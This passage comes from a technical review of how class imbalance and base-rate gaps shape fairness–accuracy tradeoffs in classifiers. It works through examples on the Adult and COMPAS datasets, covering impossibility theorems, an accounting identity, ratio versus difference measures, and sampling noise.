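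Nobody can observe η in either dataset, because each person has a single yes-or-no label. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) proposes a way to estimate the best possible trade-off, but it needs soft labels, meaning a probability for each person. In *Balancing Fairness and Accuracy in Data-Restricted Binary Classification*, Lazri, Dervovic and colleagues (2024) trained a generator on Adult, produced a million artificial records, sorted these into 256 cells of similar people, and treated the share of positives in each cell as η. They could then calculate the most accurate fair classifier directly. When it had access to the protected attribute, this classifier could typically satisfy any one group criterion exactly with little loss of accuracy. The result is approximate, because the cells blur differences between people, but it suggests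 that Adult has enough people near the threshold for a careful method to avoid large losses, despite its class imbalance.

### Why balanced accuracy has a different threshold

The class ratio has a much more direct effect on balanced accuracy. Suppose a classifier changes its prediction for one person from negative to positive, in a dataset of n people. With probability η the person is an actual positive. There are πn of these, so the true positive rate rises by 1/(πn). With probability 1 − η the person is an actual negative, and the true negative rate falls by 1/((1 − π)n). Averaging the two effects gives the expected change in balanced accuracy:

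½ × [η / (πn) − (1 − η) / ((1 − π)n)] = (η − π) / (2π(1 − π)n)

The result is positive whenever η is greater than π. A classifier that maximises balanced accuracy should therefore select everyone whose probability of a positive label is above the dataset's average, while one that maximises plain accuracy should select everyone above ½. Menon and Williamson derive the same threshold differently, by making the relative weight of the two errors depend on π.

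On Adult the two thresholds are 0.248 and 0.50. For anyone whose η is between them, changing the prediction from negative to positive lowers accuracy and raises balanced accuracy. Suppose a fairness method makes this change for 1,000 people with η = 0.35. About 350 of the new predictions will be right and 650 wrong, the reverse of before. Accuracy falls by 300/45,222, or 0.7 points. The true positive rate rises by 350/11,208 (3.1 points) and the true negative rate falls by 650/34,014 (1.9 points), so balanced accuracy rises by 0.6 points.

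On COMPAS, with no rearrest as the positive label, the two thresholds are nearly equal, at 0.50 for accuracy and 0.545 for balanced accuracy. If a method gives a positive prediction to 100 more defendants with η = 0.52, accuracy rises by 0.06 points and balanced accuracy falls by 0.08 points. The two scores can still move in opposite directions, but only because of predictions for people close to both thresholds, so the changes are small.

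In Li and colleagues' experiments, reject option classification lowered accuracy on Adult but raised balanced accuracy. The gap between Adult's two thresholds, π for balanced accuracy and one half for accuracy, explains why. The reported figures imply that only about 28 percent of the additional positive predictions were correct, which is above π but well below one half.

Training can have the same effect. Zhao, Coston and colleagues trained a network to minimise errors on both labels equally, which amounts to optimising balanced accuracy, and then measured its plain error rates. On Adult it made substantially more errors than fairness methods that used the ordinary objective, but on COMPAS it lost the least accuracy of the methods tested. They attribute the difference to the class ratio. The thresholds support this explanation, because a network trained that way on Adult will select many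 people with an η between 0.25 and 0.50, which raises the plain error rate.

### Exchanging predictions at a fixed selection rate

Some of the measured loss of accuracy from fairness methods may come from selecting more or fewer people than before. Goethals, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *Resource-Constrained Fairness*, remove this effect by fixing the number of positive predictions, as when a university has a limited number of places. A method can then become fairer only by taking positive predictions from some people and giving them to the same number of others.

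Let p be the share of people in the dataset who lose a positive prediction, which equals the share who gain one. *Recall*, or the true positive rate, can fall by at most p/π. This happens when everyone who loses a positive prediction is an actual positive and everyone who gains one is an actual negative, because the number of true positives then falls by pn, out of πn actual positives. For p = 2 percent, the limit is 8.1 percentage points on Adult and 3.7 on COMPAS.

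Goethals and colleagues give the corresponding limit for accuracy as p, but each exchange changes two predictions and can create two errors. If a classifier makes one exchange in a dataset of 100 people and both new predictions are wrong, accuracy falls by 2 points while p is 1 percent. With their definition of p, the correct limit is 2p, or 4 points on both datasets when p is 2 percent. If p were instead the share of people whose predictions change, the limits would be p for accuracy and p/(2π) for recall. Under either definition, the class ratio affects the limit for recall but not the one for accuracy.

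The expected loss from an exchange depends on the two people involved. If a person with probability η₁ gives up a positive prediction to a person with probability η₂, the expected number of true positives falls by η₁ − η₂, and the number of errors rises by twice that amount. At a fixed selection rate, therefore,

accuracy loss = 2π × recall loss

The factor 2π is about 0.5 on Adult and 1.1 on COMPAS, so a 2-point loss in recall corresponds to a loss in accuracy of 1 point on Adult and slightly more than 2 points on COMPAS. This relation holds in the results of Goethals and colleagues, who enforced demographic parity at every selection rate from 1 to 100 percent and averaged the losses, given here in percentage points.

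| Score | Average loss on Adult | Average loss on COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Recall | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Precision | 2.5 | 2.6 |

Fairness reduces accuracy more on COMPAS, recall more on Adult, and precision about equally on both, although all three rows describe the same predictions. The COMPAS column needs some caution because the classifier was probably predicting Northpointe's risk score rather than rearrest. The label in this version is "low risk", and its gap of 24.6 points between black and white defendants is close to the gap in the risk scores and almost twice the gap in rearrests. The relation between accuracy and recall holds for any label.

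Goethals and colleagues also altered Adult in four ways, one at a time, and measured the loss in precision from demographic parity. The loss shrank when they reduced the base-rate gap, removed part of the disadvantaged group, or added noise to everyone's features. Noise makes people harder to tell apart, so the η values in an exchange differ less. The loss grew when they added noise only to the disadvantaged group's features. They did not vary π separately, but these results agree with the theory that the base-rate gap, the group ratio and the predictability of the labels all affect the loss.

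### Equalized odds

Zhao and Gordon's bound applies to demographic parity, not to equalized odds. A perfect classifier satisfies equalized odds whatever the base rates. Its demographic parity gap equals the base-rate gap, so the version of the bound for approximate parity only requires the error sum to be at least zero. Zhao, Coston and colleagues give this as their reason for preferring equalized odds as a training goal.

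An imperfect classifier usually has to give up some accuracy to satisfy equalized odds. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which two groups have base rates of 50 and 30 percent. Choosing a threshold for each group so that their error rates are equal lowers accuracy from 75.1 to 72.9 percent. Precision in the second group also drops, from 68.5 to 53.9 percent. The size of these losses depends on how well the features predict the label in each group, so better features can reduce the accuracy loss from equalized odds, in principle to zero. They cannot do this for demographic parity.

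The overall base rate does appear in a bound for classifiers that satisfy equalized odds and also try to reduce the demographic parity gap. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that their overall error rate is at least

min(π, 1 − π) × (1 − demographic parity gap / base-rate gap)

Under equalized odds, the demographic parity gap equals the base-rate gap multiplied by the difference between the true and false positive rates, so it can shrink only if the classifier becomes less informative. Halving the gap this way requires accepting an error rate of at least 12 percent on Adult and 23 percent on COMPAS. Closing it completely raises those minimums to 25 and 47 percent, the same error rates as always predicting the more common label. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) also shows geometrically that, when base rates are unequal, demographic parity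 and equalized odds can both hold only if the true and false positive rates are equal, which makes the classifier no better than guessing.

In this bound, it is the balanced dataset that has the higher minimum error, because a constant guess is less accurate there.

### The same gap with different class ratios

In a small example, we can vary π while keeping the base-rate gap and the group ratio fixed. Groups A and B have 80 people each. The features divide them into "likely" people, with η = 0.9, and "unlikely" people, with η = 0.1.

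| Dataset | Likely people in A | Likely people in B | Base rate of A | Base rate of B | π |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 50 | 30 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Imbalanced | 25 | 5 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

In both datasets, the most accurate classifier selects the likely people and is right 90 percent of the time. It selects 20 more people from A than from B. To reach demographic parity, it has to reject 20 likely people in A, accept 20 unlikely people in B, or do some of each. Each change reduces the number of correct predictions by |2η − 1| = 0.8 on average, so 20 changes reduce it by 16 out of 160. Accuracy therefore falls by 10 points, from 90 to 80 percent, in both datasets, and halving π does not change the loss.

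The loss of accuracy changes if some people's outcomes are less predictable. In the next table, the two "borderline" datasets have the same base rates as before, but some people now have an η of 0.6 or 0.4.

| Dataset | η of the people in A | η of the people in B | π | Accuracy before | Accuracy cost of parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear-cut, balanced | 50 at 0.9, 30 at 0.1 | 30 at 0.9, 50 at 0.1 | 0.50 | 90.0% | 10.0 points |
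| Clear-cut, imbalanced | 25 at 0.9, 55 at 0.1 | 5 at 0.9, 75 at 0.1 | 0.25 | 90.0% | 10.0 points |
| Borderline, balanced | 40 at 0.9, 16 at 0.6, 24 at 0.1 | 24 at 0.9, 16 at 0.4, 40 at 0.1 | 0.50 | 84.0% | 4.0 points |
| Borderline, imbalanced | 10 at 0.9, 24 at 0.6, 46 at 0.1 | 5 at 0.9, 75 at 0.1 | 0.25 | 85.5% | 5.5 points |

The borderline datasets start with larger differences in selection rates because most of their borderline people in A are just above the threshold. Parity still reduces accuracy less in these datasets, because each borderline change loses only 0.2 of a correct prediction. Comparing the clear-cut balanced dataset with the borderline imbalanced one would therefore suggest that class imbalance reduces the accuracy lost to fairness, while comparing the borderline balanced dataset with the clear-cut imbalanced one would suggest the opposite. Adult and COMPAS differ in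 predictability as well as in π, so a comparison between them can mislead in the same way.

Balanced accuracy does respond to π in the clear-cut datasets, and it also depends on which group's predictions change.

| Dataset | Change made to reach parity | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Reject 20 likely people in A | 90.0% to 80.0% | 90.0% to 80.0% |
| Balanced | Accept 20 unlikely people in B | 90.0% to 80.0% | 90.0% to 80.0% |
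| Imbalanced | Reject 20 likely people in A | 90.0% to 80.0% | 82.5% to 60.8% |
| Imbalanced | Accept 20 unlikely people in B | 90.0% to 80.0% | 82.5% to 77.5% |

The imbalanced dataset has 40 positives and 120 negatives. Rejecting people in A loses 18 true positives, which is 45% of the positives, while accepting people in B adds 18 false positives, which is 15% of the negatives. The first method lowers balanced accuracy more than four times as much as the second, although both lose the same number of correct predictions.

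## What theory says about the size of disparities

When two groups have different base rates, an imperfect classifier cannot treat them equally by every measure. According to several results, the unavoidable disparities come from the base-rate gap, while the overall base rate π mostly affects which measures they appear in.

### Unequal base rates force unequal errors

Chouldechova derived a relation between four quantities that holds for any classifier in any group. If p is the group's base rate, then

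FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × TPR

The original writes the true positive rate (TPR) as 1 minus the false negative rate. The relation follows from counting a group's false positives. The number of true positives is TPR times the number of actual positives, and there are on average (1 − precision) / precision false positives for each true positive. Dividing the number of false positives by the number of actual negatives gives the false positive rate (FPR), which is therefore TPR × (1 − precision) / precision × p / (1 − p), where p / (1 − p) is the number of actual positives per actual negative.

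ProPublica's counts for the COMPAS scores provide an example. Rearrest is the positive label, and a medium or high score is the positive prediction.

| | Base rate p | p / (1 − p) | (1 − precision) / precision | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 51.4% | 1.059 | 0.588 | 72.0% | 44.8% |
| White defendants | 39.4% | 0.649 | 0.691 | 52.3% | 23.5% |

In each row, the last column is the product of the three middle columns. If a score had a precision of 60 percent and a TPR of 60 percent for both groups, the last two factors in the formula would multiply to 0.40 for both groups, and the false positive rates would be 42 percent for black defendants and 26 percent for white defendants. The difference in base rates alone would produce this 16-point gap.

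Closing the gap in false positive rates means accepting a gap in either false negative rates or precision. Chouldechova finds that if precision stays equal at the white defendants' 59 percent, giving black defendants the white false positive rate would mean missing about 70 percent of black reoffenders, compared with 28 percent now. If precision can differ, both groups could have a true positive rate of 60 percent and a false positive rate of 30 percent, but precision would be 68 percent for black defendants and 56 percent for white ones. Chouldechova considers letting precision differ the better option in at least some cases, because the alternatives reduce the disparity among one set of defendants (those who reoffend or those who don't) and may increase it among the other.

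The formula contains each group's base rate, so the size of the disparity depends on the level of the base rates as well as the gap between them. The table below keeps precision and TPR equal across groups. The middle row lowers both COMPAS base rates by 25 points, and the last row uses the base rates of men and women in Adult, with precision and TPR close to those of ordinary classifiers.

| Base rates | Precision | TPR | False positive rates | Difference | Ratio |
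|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% and 39% | 60% | 60% | 41.6% and 25.6% | 16 points | 1.6 |
| 26% and 14% | 60% | 60% | 14.1% and 6.5% | 8 points | 2.2 |
| 31.0% and 11.3% | 75% | 60% | 9.0% and 2.5% | 6 points | 3.5 |

Adult has the widest base-rate gap but the smallest difference in false positive rates, because its false positives are spread over many more negatives. Its disparity is the largest when measured as a ratio. The middle row should be read with some caution, because keeping precision at 60 percent with fewer positives requires a better classifier.

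### The same conflict for risk scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that express a probability. They consider three conditions:

- The score is calibrated within each group, so that 70 percent of the people in a group with a score of 0.7 are positive.
- Actual positives have the same average score in both groups.
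- Actual negatives have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts every label perfectly. The proof is short. Calibration makes the scores in a group add up to its number of positives. If y is the average score of the group's positives and x that of its negatives, then

x = p / (1 − p) × (1 − y)

If scores are calibrated, two groups with different base rates can have the same average score for positives and the same average score for negatives only when prediction is perfect, with positives scoring 1 and negatives scoring 0. For example, if the base rates are 51 and 39 percent and positives average 0.60 in both groups, negatives average 0.42 in the first group and 0.26 in the second. According to *The Pokémon Theorem*, later work found that every pair among demographic parity, equal error rates and calibration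 conflicts in this way.

Researchers dispute how much this matters in practice. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum et al., 2023) points out that practitioners rarely need exact equality and may accept differences of 2, 5 or even 10 points. It finds that, with such a margin, many possible models roughly equalise precision and both error rates, even when base rates differ moderately. At the COMPAS base rates, for example, the identity allows a classifier with no gap above 5 points: precision of 65 percent for black defendants and 60 percent for white defendants, TPRs of 45 and 50 percent, and FPRs of 25 and 21 percent.

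Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that meeting the three conditions approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. That doesn't contradict Bell and colleagues, because a 12-point gap in base rates can count as "nearly equal" if the conditions only have to hold to within 5 points.

A tolerance in percentage points is easy to meet when positives are rare. On Adult, a classifier with 80 percent precision and a 50 percent TPR for both sexes would have false positive rates of 5.6 percent for men and 1.6 percent for women. It would meet a 5-point tolerance on all three measures, even though men without a high income would be 3.5 times as likely as women without one to get the favourable prediction.

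### An accounting identity

The impossibility results show that some disparity must remain, without giving its total size. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, supply a total. Their result needs a score that is *globally calibrated*: of all the people with a score of 0.7, 70 percent are positive, though the share may differ between groups. For such a score and a group G,

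weighted miscalibration + weighted error imbalance = MSE × (share of G among positives − share of G among negatives)

Mean squared error (MSE) is the average of (label − score)², where each label is 1 or 0. Miscalibration is the difference between groups in the share of positives among people with the same score. Error imbalance is the difference between groups in the average score of people with the same label. Each comparison is weighted by the share of all people it covers, multiplied by g(1 − g), where g is the share of those people who belong to G. Comparisons that cover many people from both groups therefore count most.

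Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the *total unfairness budget*. Their proof twice splits a covariance, which measures how closely two quantities vary together.

1. Part of the covariance between label and group remains among people with the same score. This part is the weighted miscalibration. Global calibration makes the rest equal to the covariance between score and group.
2. Part of the covariance between score and group remains among people with the same label. This part is the weighted error imbalance. With only two labels, the rest equals the covariance between label and group, multiplied by the variance of the scores and divided by the variance of the labels.
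3. The two weighted disparities therefore add up to the covariance between label and group × (1 − variance of scores / variance of labels). For a globally calibrated score, MSE is the variance of the labels minus the variance of the scores, which turns this expression into the budget.

The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues follows. If both disparities are zero, then either the MSE is zero or the group makes up the same share of positives as of negatives, which means that base rates are equal across groups.

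The identity also covers yes-or-no classifiers if everyone with a positive prediction gets a score equal to the classifier's overall precision, and everyone with a negative prediction gets a score equal to the share of actual positives among them. These scores are always globally calibrated. For ProPublica's counts of black and white defendants, their MSE is 0.226. Black defendants make up 66.3 percent of those rearrested and 54.7 percent of the others, so the budget divided among the four gaps is 0.226 × 0.116 = 0.026.

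| Black minus white | Gap | Share of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 3.8 points | 14.5% |
| Rearrest rate among people with a low score | 6.1 points | 29.6% |
| True positive rate | 19.7 points | 23.5% |
| False positive rate | 21.4 points | 32.4% |

The shares are a poor guide to how serious each disparity is. A 6-point gap among people with low scores takes up a larger share of the budget than a 20-point gap in true positive rates, because the formula multiplies gaps in error rates by the difference between the two scores, which is 0.30 here.

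### Tests of the identity

Elzayn and Goldin tested the identity on COMPAS, Adult, German Credit and Bank Marketing. They compared black with white defendants in COMPAS and women with men in Adult, withheld the protected attribute from the models, and recalibrated every model's scores. In one experiment they trained four kinds of classifier on increasing numbers of features. As the MSE fell, the sum of the two disparities moved towards zero along the predicted line on all four datasets. An identity holds whenever its conditions do, so this result mainly confirms that the recalibration worked and that the samples were large enough.

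In the other, more informative experiment, Elzayn and Goldin applied methods from two fairness toolkits, including reweighing, reject option classification and ExpGrad with five fairness targets. Methods that reduced one kind of disparity tended to increase the other. They also tended to make the scores less accurate, which enlarged the budget. In a separate test, Elzayn and Goldin penalised a logistic regression for giving positives in different groups different average scores. On some datasets the imbalance among negatives shrank too, but on COMPAS it changed sign.

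They conclude that accuracy and fairness go together, since a more accurate score has a smaller budget. That is true of the total, but a method can still reduce one gap while lowering accuracy, and someone who cares mainly about that gap may find the tradeoff worthwhile.

### Where the class ratio enters

Elzayn and Goldin do not separate the effect of π from that of the base-rate gap. The following rewriting is not in their paper, but it takes only one step from their proof. If q is the group ratio, the covariance between label and group is q(1 − q) × base-rate gap. Putting this into the last line of the proof gives

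budget = (1 − R²) × q(1 − q) × base-rate gap

where 1 − R² = MSE / (π(1 − π)). The denominator is the MSE of a score that gives everyone the value π, so R² measures how much better the model predicts than that constant score. For the COMPAS scores, the formula gives 0.909 × 0.240 × 0.121, or 0.026 as before.

In the original form, both factors on the right-hand side depend on π. As labels become more imbalanced, the constant score's MSE falls, while the same base-rate gap produces a larger difference between the group's share of positives and its share of negatives. These two effects cancel, so π matters only through R², which measures how well the model predicts.

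Adult and COMPAS have similar budgets. The error rates of the conventional classifiers that Li and colleagues tested on Adult imply an MSE of about 0.125 and an R² of about 0.33. With women making up 32.7 percent of the data and a base-rate gap of 19.7 points, Adult's budget is about 0.029 in size, compared with 0.026 for the COMPAS scores. Adult has a wider base-rate gap than COMPAS, but its labels are easier to predict.

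Barenstein's correction of ProPublica's file changes little except π. R² stays close to 0.09, and the budget rises only slightly, to about 0.028.

Individual gaps can change even when the budget is stable. The two clear-cut datasets of "likely" and "unlikely" people from the discussion of accuracy show this. In both, the base-rate gap is 20 points and the classifier selects the likely people.

| | Balanced, π = 0.50 | Imbalanced, π = 0.25 |
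|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Demographic parity gap | 25.0 points | 25.0 points |
| R² | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Budget | 0.018 | 0.024 |
| True positive rates, A and B | 93.8% and 84.4% | 80.4% and 37.5% |
| Equal opportunity gap | 9.4 points | 42.9 points |
| False positive rates, A and B | 15.6% and 6.3% | 4.8% and 0.7% |
| FPR gap | 9.4 points | 4.1 points |

The budget rises by a third, but the equal opportunity gap more than quadruples and the FPR gap halves. In the imbalanced dataset, group B has 12 expected positives, and 7.5 of them are among its 75 unlikely people, whom the classifier rejects. Such a large equal opportunity gap is possible under a modest budget because positives are now rare and carry less weight. If negatives were rare instead, the FPR gap would be the large one.

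The example assumes that probabilities take only two values, and the figures would differ with more borderline cases. Still, it shows that class imbalance can considerably change an equal opportunity gap even when the base-rate gap, the group ratio, accuracy and the demographic parity gap stay the same.

### What the budget can hide

The disparities in the identity have signs, so opposite ones cancel. Suppose both groups have a base rate of 50 percent. A score predicts every label in group A correctly but gives everyone in group B 0.5, which is useless for telling positives from negatives. Positives average 1 in A and 0.5 in B, while negatives average 0 in A and 0.5 in B. The differences are +0.5 and −0.5, so the budget is zero.

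The other main limit is that many classifiers produce scores that are not globally calibrated, and the identity may not hold for them without recalibration. The version for yes-or-no predictions avoids this problem, but its MSE is calculated from the two derived scores and may not change in step with accuracy or F1. Elzayn and Goldin also cover only two groups at a time.

### Differences and ratios

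Suppose a classifier selects 4 percent of group A and 2 percent of group B. Members of B are half as likely to be selected as members of A, but the demographic parity gap is only 2 points, which many researchers would consider negligible.

Common rules of thumb disagree about such cases. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, give a 10-point difference as an example of a common limit. The *four-fifths rule* from US employment law instead uses a ratio, treating a selection rate below 80 percent of the most favoured group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, 2026).

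| Selection rates | Difference | Ratio | 10-point limit | Four-fifths rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% and 2% | 2 points | 0.50 | passes | fails |
| 25% and 19% | 6 points | 0.76 | passes | fails |
| 50% and 40% | 10 points | 0.80 | just passes | just passes |
| 96% and 84% | 12 points | 0.88 | fails | passes |

The four-fifths rule allows two groups' selection rates to differ by up to one fifth of the higher rate. It is therefore stricter than the 10-point limit when the higher rate is below 50 percent and more lenient when it is above. Ferrara and colleagues describe the rule as a limit of 0.2 on the difference, but the two limits are equivalent only if the favoured group's selection rate is 100 percent.

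Class imbalance tends to make ratios of selection rates look worse, because a reasonably accurate classifier selects few people when few are positive. A perfect classifier on Adult would select 31.0 percent of men and 11.3 percent of women, a ratio of 0.36. On COMPAS, with no rearrest as the positive label, it would select 48.6 percent of black defendants and 60.6 percent of white defendants, a ratio of 0.80. The difference in selection rates on Adult is less than twice that on COMPAS (20 points compared with 12), but the Adult ratio is far below the four-fifths rule's threshold, while the COMPAS ratio just passes.

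Swapping the labels can make a disparity measured as a ratio almost disappear. If two groups have selection rates of 4 and 2 percent, the ratio of their selection rates is 0.5, but the ratio of their rejection rates, 96 and 98 percent, is 0.98.

Both the difference and the ratio between false positive rates can be meaningful. Chouldechova considers a court that gives a longer sentence to everyone rated high-risk. Among people who would not reoffend, the average extra penalty for black defendants compared with white defendants is the difference in false positive rates times the difference between the two sentences. If a high-risk rating means 12 months in prison and a low-risk one means none, the COMPAS rates give 0.214 × 12, or 2.6 months. A black defendant who would not reoffend is then 1.9 times as likely to be imprisoned as a white one, which is the ratio of the rates.

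Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, prefers ratios for rare outcomes because a small difference can hide a disproportionate harm. But when both rates are close to zero, a ratio may reflect little more than chance. If a classifier wrongly rejects 3 people in 1,000 from one group and 1 in 1,000 from another, the ratio is 3, and one more error in the second group would halve it to 1.5. Than's remedy is to set a minimum value, or floor, for the denominator. With a floor of 1 percent, the result is 0.3 percent divided by 1 percent, or 0.3, both before and after the extra error. Someone still has to choose the floor, so reporting both rates along with their difference and ratio is simpler.

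### Few positives make error rates noisy

Some measured disparities are only sampling error. A test set with a third of Adult's cleaned data would contain about 930 non-white women, perhaps 100 of them with a high income. Suppose a classifier identifies 60 of the 100. The standard error of its true positive rate is

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 100) = 0.049

and the 95 percent confidence interval is 0.60 ± 1.96 × 0.049, or roughly 50 to 70 percent. An equal opportunity gap of 8 points between this group and a much larger one could easily be due to chance. Even if there were no true gap, the measured one would average about 4 points, ignoring its sign.

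If half of the 930 women had high incomes, the interval for their true positive rate would shrink from about ±10 to ±4.5 points. But the noise depends on the number of positives, not their share, and the rates are noisier on COMPAS than on Adult, even though COMPAS has more balanced labels. A third of the COMPAS data contains about 270 white defendants with a new arrest, and a third of Adult contains about 550 women with a high income. With a true positive rate of 60 percent, the intervals are ±5.8 points for the white defendants and ±4.1 for the women.

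Ferrara and colleagues found wider intervals for equal opportunity than for demographic parity on both datasets, since selection rates use everyone in the group.

One proposal is to replace fixed limits with a statistical test that adapts to the size of the group. The test compares a subgroup's selection rate with that of everyone else to assess whether chance could explain the difference.

1. Count the selected and rejected people inside and outside the subgroup.
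2. If all four counts are at least 30, calculate the usual confidence interval for a difference between two rates.
3. If any count is smaller, use a Bayesian method. Add 1 to each count, draw many sets of rates that are plausible given these counts, and take the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the differences.
4. Report a violation if the interval does not include zero.

The Bayesian method is necessary because the usual formula fails for very small groups. One Adult test set had only two girls under 18 whose race was recorded as "other". The usual formula put their selection rate between 19.2 and 20.4 percentage points below everyone else's, which is far too narrow a range for two people, because the formula treats a rate of zero in the sample as certain. The Bayesian interval ran from 19 points below to 49 points above. For the 1,522 black people in the test set, both methods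 gave intervals of about 10 to 13 points below everyone else's rate.

The test also has a minimum subgroup size, which depends on the rejection rate. If a classifier rejects half of all people, a subgroup of 10 needs at least 9 rejections before the test detects a disadvantage. If it rejects 90 percent, a subgroup needs at least 35 members, all rejected. This is because 35 people chosen at random would all be rejected about 2.5 percent of the time (0.9³⁵), and a smaller group would be entirely rejected by chance more often. Rare positive predictions therefore make it hard to detect that a small group is at a disadvantage, whatever the true disparity.

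Ferrara and colleagues compared their test with the 10-point limit on 20 random splits of each dataset. For one small COMPAS subgroup, the gap exceeded the limit in roughly half the splits, but the test consistently found too little evidence. For one large Adult subgroup, the gap stayed within the limit but was statistically significant. In a doctoral thesis that includes this work, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) argues that fixed limits generally cause false alarms in small groups and miss disparities in large ones.

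In a large enough group, a significance test will detect a gap too small to matter, and in a small group, a result of "no violation" may only mean there was too little data. Testing many groups also produces false alarms. Adult's categories for race, age and sex form 89 subgroups, counting single attributes and all combinations, and the test uses a 5 percent level for each, so about four subgroups would fail on average even if a classifier had no true disparities.

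## Comparisons between datasets

The suggestion that class imbalance explains the larger losses on Adult comes from an experiment on small combined groups, such as non-white women. Kobayashi and Nakao wanted to reduce *intersectional bias*, a disadvantage that affects a combination of groups and may not show up when one compares races or sexes separately. In their example, a lender approves 67 percent of non-white applicants and 82 percent of white ones, and 72 percent of women and 83 percent of men. The lender rejects every non-white woman, yet both comparisons pass the four-fifths rule, with ratios of 0.81 and 0.87.

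### The experiment on Adult and COMPAS

Most fairness methods compare two groups at a time. Kobayashi and Nakao extended them to four groups (white and non-white men and women) in these steps:

1. Split the data into every possible pair of groups, which gives six pairs.
2. Apply an ordinary fairness method to each pair. Each person belongs to three of the pairs and so gets three predictions.
3. Combine the predictions into a score, equal to 0.75 × the share of positive predictions + 0.25 × the average predicted probability. Two positive predictions out of three, with probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, give 0.75 × 0.67 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.65.
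4. Choose a score threshold for each group. Among the thresholds that keep the disparity below a chosen limit, take those with the highest balanced accuracy.

They applied the extension to four methods and three fairness criteria, though not every method suits every criterion.

| Method | What it changes | Criteria tested |
|---|---|---|
| Massaging | Some labels in the training data | Demographic parity |
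| Adversarial debiasing | The training | All three |
| Reject option classification | Predictions near the threshold | Demographic parity |
| Hardt and colleagues' correction | Finished predictions | Equalized odds, equal opportunity |

Each method had three versions, one for sex alone, one for race alone, and one with the extension to all four groups. The comparison also included logistic regression without mitigation. Five-fold cross-validation used each fifth of the data once as the test set and trained the classifier on the other four fifths.

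Disparity was the largest difference between any group's rate and the rate for the whole dataset, with a limit of 0.03. For equalized odds, the rate was the average of a group's true and false positive rates. A group with a high true positive rate and a low false positive rate could therefore appear to have no disparity.

The extension reduced disparities more than the ordinary methods did in every comparison on both datasets. These are some of the disparities before and after:

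| Criterion | Adult, plain classifier | Adult, extension | COMPAS, extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Equalized odds | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Equal opportunity | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

Several results exceed the limit of 0.03, probably because of sampling error. One Adult test set contains about 560 non-white women, of whom perhaps 60 have a high income, so the standard error of their true positive rate is around 0.05.

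Balanced accuracy fell most clearly on Adult under equalized odds. The plain classifier scored about 0.82, while Hardt and colleagues' correction scored 0.77 when applied to sex alone (the worse of its two ordinary versions) and 0.74 with the extension. On COMPAS, the extension did not score significantly lower than the ordinary methods, and in some cases it scored higher. Kobayashi and Nakao thought the results might be "due to the difference of the balance of negative and positive classes", and recommended studying more accuracy measures.

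### Rival explanations

Kobayashi and Nakao used balanced accuracy, which weights both labels equally, so the larger loss on Adult cannot come from the extra weight that plain accuracy gives the more common label. If class imbalance caused the larger loss, it must have done so by changing the classifier's error rates.

Adult's class ratio also does not always lead to a large loss in balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy fell clearly with only some methods and criteria, although all the Adult experiments used the same labels. The class ratio could still make certain methods lose more, but a difference between two datasets is not enough evidence for that.

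Adult and COMPAS also differ in how well a classifier can predict their labels. Kobayashi and Nakao plot their COMPAS accuracies without printing the values, but *Formal Group Fairness and Accuracy in Automated Decision Making* (Langenberg, Ma and colleagues, 2023) reports a balanced accuracy of 0.669 for an unmitigated classifier on black and white defendants. The table lists this with the other main differences. The standard errors are estimates based on the number of people with each label and typical error rates.

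| Property | Adult | COMPAS | Possible effect on the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall base rate π | 24.8% | 54.5% | Thresholds that suit accuracy may not suit balanced accuracy on Adult |
| Base-rate gap by sex | about 20 points | about 11 points | More disparity to remove on Adult |
| Balanced accuracy without mitigation | 0.82 | about 0.67 | More accuracy to lose on Adult |
| People | 45,222 | 6,167 | Small losses are easier to detect on Adult |
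| Standard error of balanced accuracy in one test set | 0.4 points | 1.3 points | Small losses are easier to detect on Adult |
| Smallest combined group | 2,812 non-white women | 480 white women | Disparities are noisier on COMPAS |
| Features related to sex | Include "husband" and "wife" | No comparable feature | Sex is harder to hide from a classifier on Adult |

Part of the contrast could arise simply because Adult is easier to predict than COMPAS. The plain classifier on Adult was 32 points above the 0.50 baseline, while a typical classifier on COMPAS is only about 17 points above it. When the Adult score fell from 0.82 to 0.74, it lost a quarter of its margin over the baseline. The same proportional loss on COMPAS would be only about 4 points.

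COMPAS also has a smaller sample than Adult, so a real decline there could fail to reach significance. A 1-point loss would be smaller than the standard error on a single COMPAS test set but more than twice the standard error on Adult. An 8-point loss should have been detectable on either dataset, so noise can't explain the whole difference.

The difference in base rates between groups explains an accuracy loss less directly under equalized odds than under demographic parity. It can still contribute, because imperfect classifiers tend to have different error rates in groups with different base rates.

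The features related to sex could matter for adversarial debiasing, which is designed to hide the protected attribute from the classifier. They matter less for Hardt and colleagues' correction, which uses that attribute to adjust predictions. The difficulty of hiding sex is unlikely to be the main cause of the fall to 0.74, since the fall occurred with Hardt and colleagues' correction.

Adult and COMPAS allow only one comparison, and they differ in every property in the table. Even a perfectly measured difference in losses could therefore fit any of these explanations, or several together.

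### How the class ratio could act through the threshold

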